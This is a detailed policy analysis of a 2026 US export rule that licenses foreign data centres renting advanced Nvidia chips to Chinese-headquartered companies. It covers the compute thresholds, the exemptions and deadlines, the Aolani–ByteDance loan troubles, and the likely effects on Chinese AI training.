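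The government has also given sellers less help in working out what it wants. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that penalties were rising while official training and outreach had slowed. Ten days before the rule took effect, Powers (2026) similarly complained in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. This makes it easier to believe the cloud executive who told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply.

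Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose a civil fine of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $30 million order, the fine could reach $60 million. A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would probably hurt a server maker more than any fine. CSIS notes that pending bills could raise the fines.

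A civil fine generally doesn't depend on intent. The country licence requirement applies whether or not the seller knows how the chips will be used, unlike the data-centre requirement, which applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of their use. A seller that ships to a Thai company without a licence because it honestly but wrongly believes the company's parent is American has still broken the rule. Holding a lawful shipment for a month delays the sale and angers the customer, but shipping an unlawful one could bring a fine of twice the price of the goods or end the seller's export business.

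### Three orders compared

The rule applies differently to the same 100 servers depending on the buyer and its tenants. None of the buyers in these cases has a Chinese parent company.

| Buyer | Country licence | Data-centre licence |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company building in Malaysia | Not needed, but the shipment must be reported | Needed only if the site will supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies |
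| Malaysian-owned cloud with local customers | Needed | Not needed |
| Singapore-owned cloud with a Chinese tenant | Needed | Needed if the tenant will get more than 12 million TPP |

For the American company, the seller has to prove who the buyer's parent company is and ask who will rent the servers, and can then ship at once. The seller has to ask about tenants because the exclusion removes only the country licence requirement. If the American company planned to rent the servers to a large Chinese internet group, the seller would need a data-centre licence, just as it would for a local buyer.

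The Malaysian company is the awkward case for BIS. It has no Chinese owner or customers, but its seller has to apply for a licence and wait because of the company's address. The American company with the same local customers faces no such requirement. BIS could answer that an address is something it can check in advance, and that a company with honest papers may still pass its servers to someone else. A quick approval would make the difference tolerable, but the company has to order servers, borrow money and promise capacity to customers before it knows how long approval will take.

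The changes on 19 November affected the Singapore company's order most. A week earlier, its seller would generally have needed no licence for the chips. Now the seller needs a country licence whatever the tenant does, and may also need a data-centre licence, depending on how much the tenant rents. The 100 servers hold 800 chips with a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so a Chinese tenant that rented all of them would be just over the limit. If it rented half of them, and no other Chinese computing power at the site or linked sites counted towards the limit, the seller would need only the country licence. But BIS could still ask about the tenant before granting that licence, so staying under the limit may not help a buyer like this much.

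### Customer checks since 19 November

Little is publicly known about how sellers have changed their checks. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro have not published a new customer questionnaire, contract or compliance policy in response to the rule. The main evidence of a change is still the halt itself, and The Straits Times report does not describe what sellers now ask their customers.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report, adds that cloud providers in the region must prove that their end users are not restricted companies. It doesn't say what would count as proof. It links the requirement to the 90-day deadline for data centres that already have Chinese customers, so this may be a government requirement for those data centres rather than a new check by Nvidia.

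As soon as the rule took effect, the law firm Wiley told data-centre operators and exporters to update their compliance procedures, and Morrison Foerster told them to review their customer checks and contracts. The obvious changes for a server maker would be to ask buyers for a list of their tenants and the tenants' ultimate parents, and to require buyers by contract to report new ones. These checks may be harder than Nvidia's review of its Asian customers earlier in the year, because they have to cover tenants that have no contract with Nvidia or the server makers.

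## The licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies

Sellers have to ask about a data centre's tenants because of section 744.24, which BIS added to the export regulations on 19 November 2026. The section requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the company doing so knows they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The D:5 group has more than 20 members, including Iran, North Korea and Sudan, but Chinese companies are clearly the main concern. In its introduction to the rule, BIS argues that computing power on this scale can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage.

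Whether the section applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country, though Johnson describes the restriction as one on data centres in the embargoed countries themselves. A data centre in Norway, or an American company's data centre in Japan, falls under the section if it rents to a Shenzhen company.

A data centre inside the United States apparently does not need a licence to serve Chinese companies, because moving servers from Texas to Virginia is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country. The 2009 opinion therefore still seems to apply to a Shenzhen company that rents chips in Virginia. This looks odd in a rule about remote access, although US investigators can at least demand the data centre operator's records without a foreign government's help.

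### What the seller has to know

As elsewhere in the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. Officials may infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded or wilfully avoided the facts, so Dell can't protect itself by not asking who the tenants are.

The test applies at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A seller that checked the tenants properly before shipping should not be liable under this section if the data centre signs a large Chinese customer a year later.

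It is less clear how much checking is enough. Under BIS's long-standing general guidance, a seller who sees no warning signs may rely on what the customer tells it. But in its summary of the November rule, BIS demands "robust due diligence" from both exporters and data centres, which suggests that a customer's word may not be enough. A cautious seller will probably treat a cloud provider's refusal to name its tenants as a warning sign.

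The requirement covers "direct or indirect" access and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a Singapore reseller rents a thousand chips from a data centre and sublets them to a company in Hangzhou, the requirement still applies, even though the reseller isn't Chinese. The word "for" may also cover a contractor that trains a model on a Chinese company's orders without giving that company a login.

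A reseller abroad also cannot rely on the usual allowance for small amounts of American content. Foreign-made products normally escape US control if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of their value, or 10 per cent for some destinations. Morrison Foerster says this allowance does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. This probably changes little for an AI server, because the chips make up so much of its price. It could matter more for a prefabricated data hall sold with its cooling and power equipment.

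### The threshold in chips and servers

Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The regulations calculate the TPP of a chip with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Chip designers usually advertise the doubled figure, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it again. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

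Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a peak of 3,958 trillion eight-bit operations per second, but this figure is for calculations with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The regulations use the dense figure, which excludes the shortcut and is half as high, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast but the multiplier doubles, so the TPP is the same.

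On this measure, 757 H100s have a combined TPP of 11,984,824, and the 758th takes the total to 12,000,656. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so 94 servers stay under the threshold and 95 exceed it. Mistakenly using the headline speed would give a limit of half as many chips.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's dense figures for a server with eight B200 chips, from its Blackwell generation, work out at 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second per chip. The Blackwell chips in the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 connected chips, are slightly faster.

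| Chip | Dense eight-bit speed (trillions per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of eight |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers of eight |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 NVL72 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 |

These numbers are small for the industry. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 of them need just under one megawatt, while developers now plan AI data centres of a hundred megawatts or more.

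A tenant can still do serious work below the threshold. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections. A tenant with 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months. The leading models of 2026 probably need far more computing power, so the threshold still seems low enough to hinder a company that wants to compete with them.

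TPP is also a crude measure of what a tenant can do. It leaves out memory and the speed of the connections between chips, both of which matter a great deal in training. And because TPP is a rate, a thousand H100s have the same TPP whether a customer rents them for one night or a year, which is awkward for cloud providers that rent by the hour.

How much computing power a data centre can rent out without a licence also depends on whether its Chinese tenants share one allowance. In its introduction, BIS refers both to computing power for "an entity" and to computing power for "companies". If each tenant has its own allowance, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies without passing the threshold. If BIS adds the tenants together, the second tenant would put the data centre over the threshold. The word "aggregate" fits the second reading somewhat better,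 although it may only mean adding up the chips. A careful operator would count all its Chinese tenants together.

### Linked data centres

BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The facilities can be far apart, because a digital link is enough.

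Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of three sites. Each site supplies about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold. If the company runs the sites as a single system, the total is about 23.7 million TPP and its suppliers need a licence, but they apparently don't need one if the sites are really separate.

The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest. One reason may be that large cloud providers often run their chips as a shared pool and assign each job to whichever machines are free. A customer with the right to use any machine in a pool of 5,000 might count as having access to all of them, even if it never uses more than 300 at once. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method for adding up sites key issues for companies to raise in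 their comments to BIS.

### When the tenants change

Section 744.24 can apply to chips that are already installed in a data centre. Suppose a Thai company filled its data centre with H100s in 2025 to serve local banks, and in March 2027 it rents 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The chips stay in Thailand, but BIS requires a licence from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

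The requirement depends on treating the new use as an in-country transfer. It puts a continuing duty on companies that may never have dealt with BIS. A Thai operator would have to keep checking who its tenants are and who owns them for as long as it runs the chips. If a Chinese group bought a large German tenant, the data centre would start supplying a Chinese-headquartered company without any change to its hardware.

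### Applications and the recommender exemption

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that the January 2026 rule kept for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered owners, but it hasn't explained why it treats the two differently. Perhaps it sees renting as less dangerous because a data centre operator can cut off a customer, and BIS can require the operator to screen its customers as a condition of the licence, as the January rule does for buyers in China.

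No licence is needed for "commercial recommender systems". These predict which products, videos or posts a person will like and rank them accordingly. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of users, and says it exempts the systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI.

The exemption depends on how the chips are used, not on the customer or the type of chip. A Chinese shopping company can apparently rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to rank products without making the data centre's operator subject to section 744.24. If it also rents 1,000 to train a language model, those chips need a licence. The operator's suppliers may still need country licences for all 6,000, because the exemption applies only to the data-centre licence requirement.

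### The deadline of 17 February 2027

BIS set a deadline for data centres that had supplied a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before the rule's publication date. Any such data centre that "wishes to continue providing these services" must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date "or face future export restrictions". Counted from 19 November 2026, the 90 days end on 17 February 2027.

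The February deadline applies to existing facilities that intend to continue the service, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) and Stan correctly report. Press summaries often wrongly extend it to every cloud provider. Under this provision, a provider needs no licence by February if it has no customers from D:5 countries or Macau, if its Chinese customers stay under the threshold, or, apparently, if it only runs Chinese customers' recommender systems. A data centre that takes on its first large Chinese customer after publication does not get the 90 days and needs the licence first.

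The data centre must obtain the licence by the deadline, not just apply for it. An ordinary application can take 90 days or more, so even a data centre that applied on the first day could miss the deadline.

It's also unclear what such a data centre should apply for. A BIS licence normally authorises an export, a reexport or a transfer. If the chips arrived two years ago and the tenant hasn't changed, there may be no new transaction to authorise. The cloud executive who complained to the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" may have been referring partly to this problem.

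BIS is not known to have published any guidance on section 744.24 by early December. Its closest guidance, issued on 31 May, covers Chinese-headquartered owners and refers applicants to the general part of the regulations on licence applications. That guidance also promised that operators could keep using their chips "until further notice", but an operator with a large Chinese tenant can probably no longer rely on this, because the November rule appears to be that notice.

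The penalty is also unusual, because BIS threatens these data centres with "future export restrictions" and doesn't mention fines in that sentence. It could refuse them licences for new chips, or put them on the Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. That would hurt a cloud provider that plans to expand or needs spare parts. A data centre that already has all the chips it wants might keep its Chinese tenant and take the risk.

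### Whether BIS can control a service through the chips

A legal objection to the rule is that it regulates a service BIS itself had placed outside the export regulations. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it.

BIS would presumably answer that it is regulating the hardware. It has long required licences for otherwise uncontrolled goods when the seller knows they will go into missiles or nuclear plants, and since October 2022 it has done the same for goods bound for supercomputers in China. A rule based on how a data centre will use its chips follows the same pattern.

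This answer is strong for new shipments, since a server that leaves a factory for Malaysia is plainly an export or reexport. It's weaker when a data centre only changes its tenants. BIS can argue that a large Chinese tenant brings a new end use or end user, so taking one on is an in-country transfer. The data centre could reply that it is still the end user and still uses its chips to rent out computing power.

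BIS's case is weakest against a data centre that keeps serving the same tenant, because neither the user nor the use has changed. That may be why BIS threatened to restrict future exports to these data centres. Its wide discretion over new licences lets it put pressure on a foreign company even where it has no power to forbid the service.

A court may not settle the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations in court, so a company would have to show that the agency clearly exceeded its powers, or raise the argument in its defence after BIS had penalised it. Few companies that depend on BIS for licences will want to challenge it. The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the dispute if Congress passed it.

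### The dispute about earlier projects

Morrison Foerster also thinks there are grounds to dispute BIS's claims about data centres that took on Chinese tenants before November 2026. If suppliers already needed a licence to ship to some of these data centres, BIS could penalise companies for shipments they believed were lawful. The government generally has five years to bring such a case, so it could still bring cases over shipments made as far back as the autumn of 2023.

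The argument probably depends on the meaning of the word "for". BIS says that companies already needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" an entity headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips to fill a data centre that it had promised to a single Chinese tenant, the chips would arguably be for the tenant, even though the Malaysian company owned them.

The older regulation gives this reading little support. As an example of the entities it had in mind, BIS gave "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" located outside China and certain other countries. Such a provider would receive the chips itself, whereas a Chinese company that rents from another company's cloud receives only computing power. According to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, a cloud company that supplies computing power in this way is not exporting.

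In November, these rentals were also generally thought to have been lawful. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, writes that the new rule closes a loophole that still let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely. If the earlier rules had already required a licence for such projects, there would have been much less of a loophole to close.

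BIS has a better argument about some individual projects. If a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them for their whole working life, the local company perhaps owned them only on paper. A court might well treat such a deal differently from an ordinary cloud contract. Companies that built a data centre for a single Chinese customer are therefore probably most at risk.

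### Splitting sites and relabelling work

Critics can also argue that the rule is easy to evade. A Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s and stay under the threshold by renting 700 from each of ten unrelated providers. It could also describe its work as recommendation systems.

Splitting the work over distant sites is a weakness in the requirement, but it slows training. Chips training a large model usually exchange results constantly, so companies put them close together and connect them with very fast links, although researchers have developed methods that need less communication. If the providers connected their sites well enough to train one model efficiently, the sites might also meet the definition of linked data centres.

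Splitting the work across sites is much more practical for running a finished model than for training one. A single server of eight chips can often hold the whole model, and different servers can answer different users without exchanging data. A Chinese company could therefore serve customers from ten small sites almost as well as from a large one. BIS wants to prevent advanced models from being trained or run, but the threshold will probably do less to prevent them from being run.

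The recommender exemption is harder to police because companies use the same chips, and increasingly similar software, for recommendation and for language models. A company with a large recommendation business, such as ByteDance, has a plausible reason to rent many thousands of chips. It could use them for recommendation during the day, when its customers are shopping or watching videos, and for training a language model at night.

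That would not work legally, because the exemption covers only the recommender system. Once the tenant used a significant part of the chips for something else, the data centre would need a licence. The knowledge test would also make it risky for the operator to ignore obvious signs of the change. But the operator would first have to notice the change, and it has little financial reason to look for one because it earns the same rent either way.

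BIS could have avoided this problem by leaving out the exemption and approving harmless recommender systems through licences. That would have added to its workload and made ordinary online shopping in Southeast Asia depend on decisions in Washington. It would also have given BIS a list of the projects. A company that relies on the exemption doesn't have to apply for a licence, so BIS may never hear of the project unless the company also needs a country licence.

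### Checking who uses the chips

The licence requirement is harder to enforce than controls on physical shipments. When officials suspect that somebody has smuggled servers to China, they can visit the data centre and count the machines. A count would not detect an illegal rental, because the servers stay in the data centre. Proposed location checks in AI chips would have the same limitation. They could show that a chip is still in Johor, but not that a company in Beijing is using it.

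The data centre's operator knows more about its customers than an inspector would, because it has their contracts, payment records and the network addresses they log in from. But a customer can sign through a new company in a third country and hide its location with a relay. If a customer rents whole machines and encrypts its work, the operator usually can't read its data either.

It can still measure how hard the chips are working, how much power they use and how much data passes between them. A long training run tends to keep hundreds of chips busy together for days or weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with the time of day. These measurements can show that a tenant is training a large model, but they are less useful for telling whether it is a language model or a recommender, since companies train both.

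Bureaucracy Times asks how the government will measure whether enforcement is working. A fall in reported Chinese rentals could mean that the tenants have left or that they have started using other names. BIS couldn't tell from the number of licences either. It would need to know how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad in total, and no public register records this.

BIS relies partly on the threat of punishment. It promises to monitor countries "that tolerate evasion" of the rule, and says they may face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. It could also blacklist the foreign companies involved or temporarily ban exports to them. This gives governments a reason to investigate data centres in their territory, but not all of them are ready to do so. On 1 December, Malaysia was still asking Washington for the names of the companies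 that import Nvidia's chips, and finding out who rents those chips is harder.

Larger tenants are harder to hide. A tenant a little over the threshold uses about a megawatt and could probably stay hidden for a long time behind a shell company. A tenant that wants tens of thousands of chips needs a large building, a power connection, bank loans and a contract that lenders will read. Many people have to know who that tenant is, and some of them may talk to a journalist or an investigator. BIS is therefore more likely to catch the largest projects, which could train the most capable models.

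## Aolani, ByteDance and Chinese use of rented chips

Reports of the halt named only one project, a plan by the Singapore cloud company Aolani to lease computing power in Malaysia to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The project would have been hard to hide. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit and that ByteDance could drop the deal.

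The banks had become nervous more than a week earlier. The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 18 November, describes a $480 million loan, probably the same credit that the Financial Times reported. Aolani had recently begun inviting banks to join. Within two days of the rule's release, bankers at five lenders were discussing whether to pull out or stay away, because they feared breaking the rule. DBS, the Singapore bank arranging the loan, declined to comment. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to let the project go ahead "in full compliance with the new ruling".

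Later accounts sound a little less final. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese summary of the financing news from 26 November, reports only that the banks asked extra questions about Aolani's loan. Bloomberg had counted four delayed loans worth $7.8 billion in the region, apparently including this one. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) notes that nobody had reported a cancellation. ByteDance has not said publicly whether it still wants the chips.

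### The planned cluster

Most of what is known about the project comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 12 March 2026, which also relied on unnamed people. According to Reuters, the plan was for about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani then had about $100 million worth, so it was planning to expand its hardware about 25-fold for one customer.

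Tom's Hardware identifies the systems as GB200 NVL72 racks supplied by Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Aivres is not named in the accounts of the halt, though it may be among the unnamed partners. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

In March, Nvidia had no objection to the cluster and held that ByteDance could lawfully use it if Aolani built it in compliance with US export controls. By November, the same chips for ByteDance needed two licences.

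It was unclear in March who would pay for all this, and it still is. The $480 million loan would cover less than a fifth of the reported cost. At about $5 million a rack, it would buy about 96 racks, or 6,900 chips. The loan may have been a first instalment, or the plan may have shrunk since March. The number of racks that had reached Malaysia before 19 November is not public.

### Why the lending stopped first

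Under the plan, Aolani would own and operate the chips. ByteDance would be unlikely to get an export license to buy them itself, because applications for Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad face a presumption of denial. Leasing would let ByteDance use the chips, and Aolani would have to finance them.

Neither the loan agreement nor ByteDance's contract is public, but deals of this kind usually follow a similar pattern. The cloud company signs a customer for several years before the chips arrive, and the customer promises to pay a minimum rent whether or not it uses them. The cloud company then borrows most of the purchase price, and its lenders take a claim on both the chips and the rent. The lenders care more about the rent, because chips lose value quickly and a lender that repossesses them has to find someone to buy or rent them.

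If Aolani had to repay the $480 million in equal yearly instalments over four years at 7 per cent interest, it would owe about $142 million a year, more than the value of all the hardware it owned in March. Its existing business could not cover that, so the banks would in effect be lending against ByteDance's promise to pay.

The promise is worth little without the licences, because if BIS refuses them, Aolani gets no chips to rent out. If BIS grants them and later withdraws permission for the tenant, Aolani still has the chips and the debt but must find another tenant for thousands of processors, perhaps while other operators in the region are doing the same. ByteDance's contract probably lets it leave if the service becomes illegal, since large customers tend to insist on such a clause.

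A bank earns a few per cent a year if the project succeeds but may lose much of its money if the project fails, and it can withdraw at almost no cost until it signs. The ban on knowingly supplying goods for a violation also covers financing them, so the bank cannot treat the licence as only its borrower's problem. Because Aolani needs the loan before it can pay for its racks, trouble with a licence affects the loan before any server fails to arrive.

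AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, cites Manoj Purush, who manages the law firm Reed Smith's Singapore office, as saying that lenders may require a borrower to show a US licence before it can draw money for chips. This could be difficult for a company like Aolani, because the server maker has to apply for the licence for a particular order and may not want to hold scarce racks for a buyer without money. The bank could avoid this problem by signing the loan now and paying it out only once the licence arrives. But two of Reuters' sources said lenders may lean towards cancelling even signed loans if the borrower has not yet drawn the money and fails to get a licence.

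Purush also pointed out that an operator that loses its main customer still has to pay for reserved power, construction and loan interest. An exit fee might not cover all of these costs.

Nvidia could take on some of the risk. It has helped other cloud companies borrow by guaranteeing their finances, supporting the resale value of their chips or promising to rent computing power from them, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia is not known to have offered Aolani similar help, and guaranteeing a project for a Chinese tenant would be odd so soon after the Megaspeed scandal.

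### The cluster and the legal threshold

The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 300 Blackwell chips of the type used in NVL72 racks. Aolani's full cluster of 36,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 1.44 billion, or 120 times the threshold. The 96 racks that the loan might buy would have 23 times the threshold, and the possible Indonesian cluster about 21 times. All three would exceed the threshold under any plausible way of counting the chips.

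Aolani therefore needs a data-centre licence if ByteDance is to use the cluster for its AI models. Its supplier also needs a country licence to ship the racks to Malaysia, since Aolani is not known to have an American parent. The hardware Aolani already owns may also need a licence. At the same price per rack, $100 million buys about 20 racks, almost five times the threshold. If ByteDance was already renting most of that hardware before the rule came out, Aolani has until 17 February to get the licence.

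The purposes in the March report do not fit the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which ByteDance might hope to use because TikTok ranks videos and sells goods. ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand for AI from its customers worldwide, according to Reuters. The Decoder adds that the company had more than a dozen AI apps and wanted to challenge Google and OpenAI globally. Answering questions in a chatbot or training the model behind it is not recommendation, even if some of the research would have helped TikTok choose videos.

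The parties could rewrite the plan around recommendation, but to stay within the exemption they would have to limit ByteDance's other AI work to 300 chips, less than one per cent of the cluster. BIS might also wonder why a company needed NVL72 racks for recommendation. Nvidia markets them mainly for their fast links, which let 72 chips work on one very large model, although big recommender systems can use such links too.

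ByteDance could also run exempt work on rented chips and train its models on the chips this frees elsewhere. That would be lawful, but it may not free many useful chips. A recommender has to respond quickly, so it generally runs near its users, and Chinese law makes it difficult to move Chinese users' data abroad. ByteDance could most easily move TikTok's work to Malaysia, but much of that probably runs outside China already. If it runs on rented American chips, using those chips for models instead would trigger the same licence requirement.

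Even a project used only for recommendation would need the country licence. BIS would then assess the risk that someone diverts the racks, and the application might be easier to defend than one for training a Chinese language model.

### Who rents, and how much

Aolani is one of several ByteDance suppliers. According to CFi.CN, the largest is DayOne, a data-centre company that has postponed its planned US share listing. Alibaba and Tencent, two other Chinese internet groups, also rely on data centres whose loans the banks have delayed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent don't publish lists of the chips they rent abroad, so the best-known cases come from leaks and accusations.

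| Chinese company | Place | Reported chips or cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwell chips, over $2.5 billion | Planned; loan in doubt |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s | Under consideration in March |
| Moonshot AI | Thailand | A GB300 cluster of unknown size | Alleged by a US official |
| Xiaohongshu | South Korea | About $600 million of financing sought | Planned; lenders asking about licences |

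Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused it of training on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand and of copying Anthropic's best model on a large scale by learning from its outputs. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, reports that many people think this accusation prompted BIS to look into data centres in Southeast Asia. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, had just come close to the leading American models in several tests. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) also links the American review to Kimi K3.

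People in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training models abroad and running them in China. Training needs more computing power, so they moved it to places where they could rent Nvidia's best chips. One of these people had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect sites in Southeast Asia. Caijing warned that a rental could still break American law if the tenant was blacklisted or hid its real owners behind a foreign shell company.

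The largest available estimate of the foreign computing power that China uses remotely is the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It comes from the South China Morning Post, as cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of 26 October. By TPP, Aolani's planned cluster equals about 91,000 H100s, or 9 per cent of the 2026 figure. Such forecasts involve a lot of guesswork, since data centres seldom name their tenants and tenants can rent through resellers.

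The share of Chinese training that depends on rented chips is harder to estimate, but figures from Rhodium Group, an American research firm, imply a rough upper limit of half. *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the firm published on 2 December, estimates that the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 will be six times what is available to Chinese companies. The ratio would be twelve if Washington effectively stopped remote access and chip smuggling and also withdrew the licences for H200 sales to China. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would therefore lose half of their computing power.

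Rentals, smuggled chips and licensed H200s together make up that half. Rentals probably account for a larger share of training than of all computing power, if Chinese companies do train their models abroad and run them at home. No Chinese company has published figures that would show whether this is true.

### Lost capacity or a change of supplier

BIS says the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of the companies they target to train advanced models on American chips, and several facts support this. The January relaxation leaves out Blackwell chips, so a company that loses a Blackwell cluster abroad cannot lawfully replace it with another at home. Moving to a different country does not avoid the data-centre licence requirement, which applies worldwide. AsiaOne reports that lenders are already asking whether a site in South Korea for the social media company Xiaohongshu needs a licence,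 although South Korea is not one of the five countries.

Chinese chips are a poor substitute for now. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. They attribute the gap in performance and efficiency between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's to US export controls. China does not lack energy, and it is spending heavily on AI. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expected Chinese AI investment to double in 2026 to $139 billion, still only around 15 to 20 per cent of the American level.

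Jensen Huang and others in the industry argue that tighter controls mostly push China to make its own chips, and that the United States would do better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Nvidia would earn more if Washington agreed. Rhodium Group places Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls on the other side. They think AI may soon speed up its own development, and that the United States has a limited time in which its lead in computing power matters most. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the Chinese labs.

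The disagreement is partly about whether American policy changes how hard China works on domestic chips. Some evidence suggests it matters less than Huang supposes. After Washington allowed H200 sales in January, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found that the decision did not seem to alter China's push to build its own AI industry, including the chips. If selling chips to China did not slow that effort, refusing to rent them may not speed it up much. But companies such as ByteDance would still have a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, and their orders would help Huawei pay to develop better ones.

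Licensed purchases could fill some of the gap. To match the TPP of Aolani's cluster, a Chinese company would need about 91,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, and approval from two governments. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Beijing can admit foreign chips selectively, or require companies to buy domestic chips as a condition of buying foreign ones.

Moving elsewhere seems more promising for running models than for training them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* relays a November report that Moonshot wanted European capacity mainly for running models, although it also asked about training clusters. Small sites below the threshold can run models without a data-centre licence. If this became common, Chinese companies would train at home on Chinese chips or H200s and rent abroad to serve foreign customers, the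 reverse of their old arrangement.

Washington may also decide to allow some rentals. In one of Rhodium Group's two scenarios, the Trump administration steers Chinese customers to the largest American cloud companies, and the American lead in computing power shrinks from seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030. In the strict scenario, the lead in 2030 is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly but only five times if it grows quickly. By then, Chinese chip production matters more than rented chips. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two scenarios.

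In 2027, a loss of training capacity seems more likely than a smooth change of supplier. The loss would probably come mostly from clusters not yet built, because BIS can block new racks fairly easily, while its power over chips already running for a Chinese tenant is less certain. Most of the capacity in the South China Morning Post's forecast for the end of 2027 is growth that projects such as Aolani's were supposed to provide. But the strict scenario's twelvefold lead also depends on stopping smuggling and ending H200 sales, so it overstates what the November rule can do by itself.

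### Reactions in China

On 12 November, four days before the rule, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity overseas and that other companies had approached data-centre operators about reserving it. Smaller AI labs were considering the same in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises the story and adds that the companies feared the scandal around Huang would help the Remote Access Security Act pass Congress. A reservation alone did not qualify a data centre for the rule's 90-day grace period.

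Neither ByteDance nor Xiaohongshu responded to reporters. They have little to gain from speaking. A public complaint would confirm how much they depend on American chips while Beijing wants companies to use Chinese ones, and it could draw attention to any American chips they still rent.

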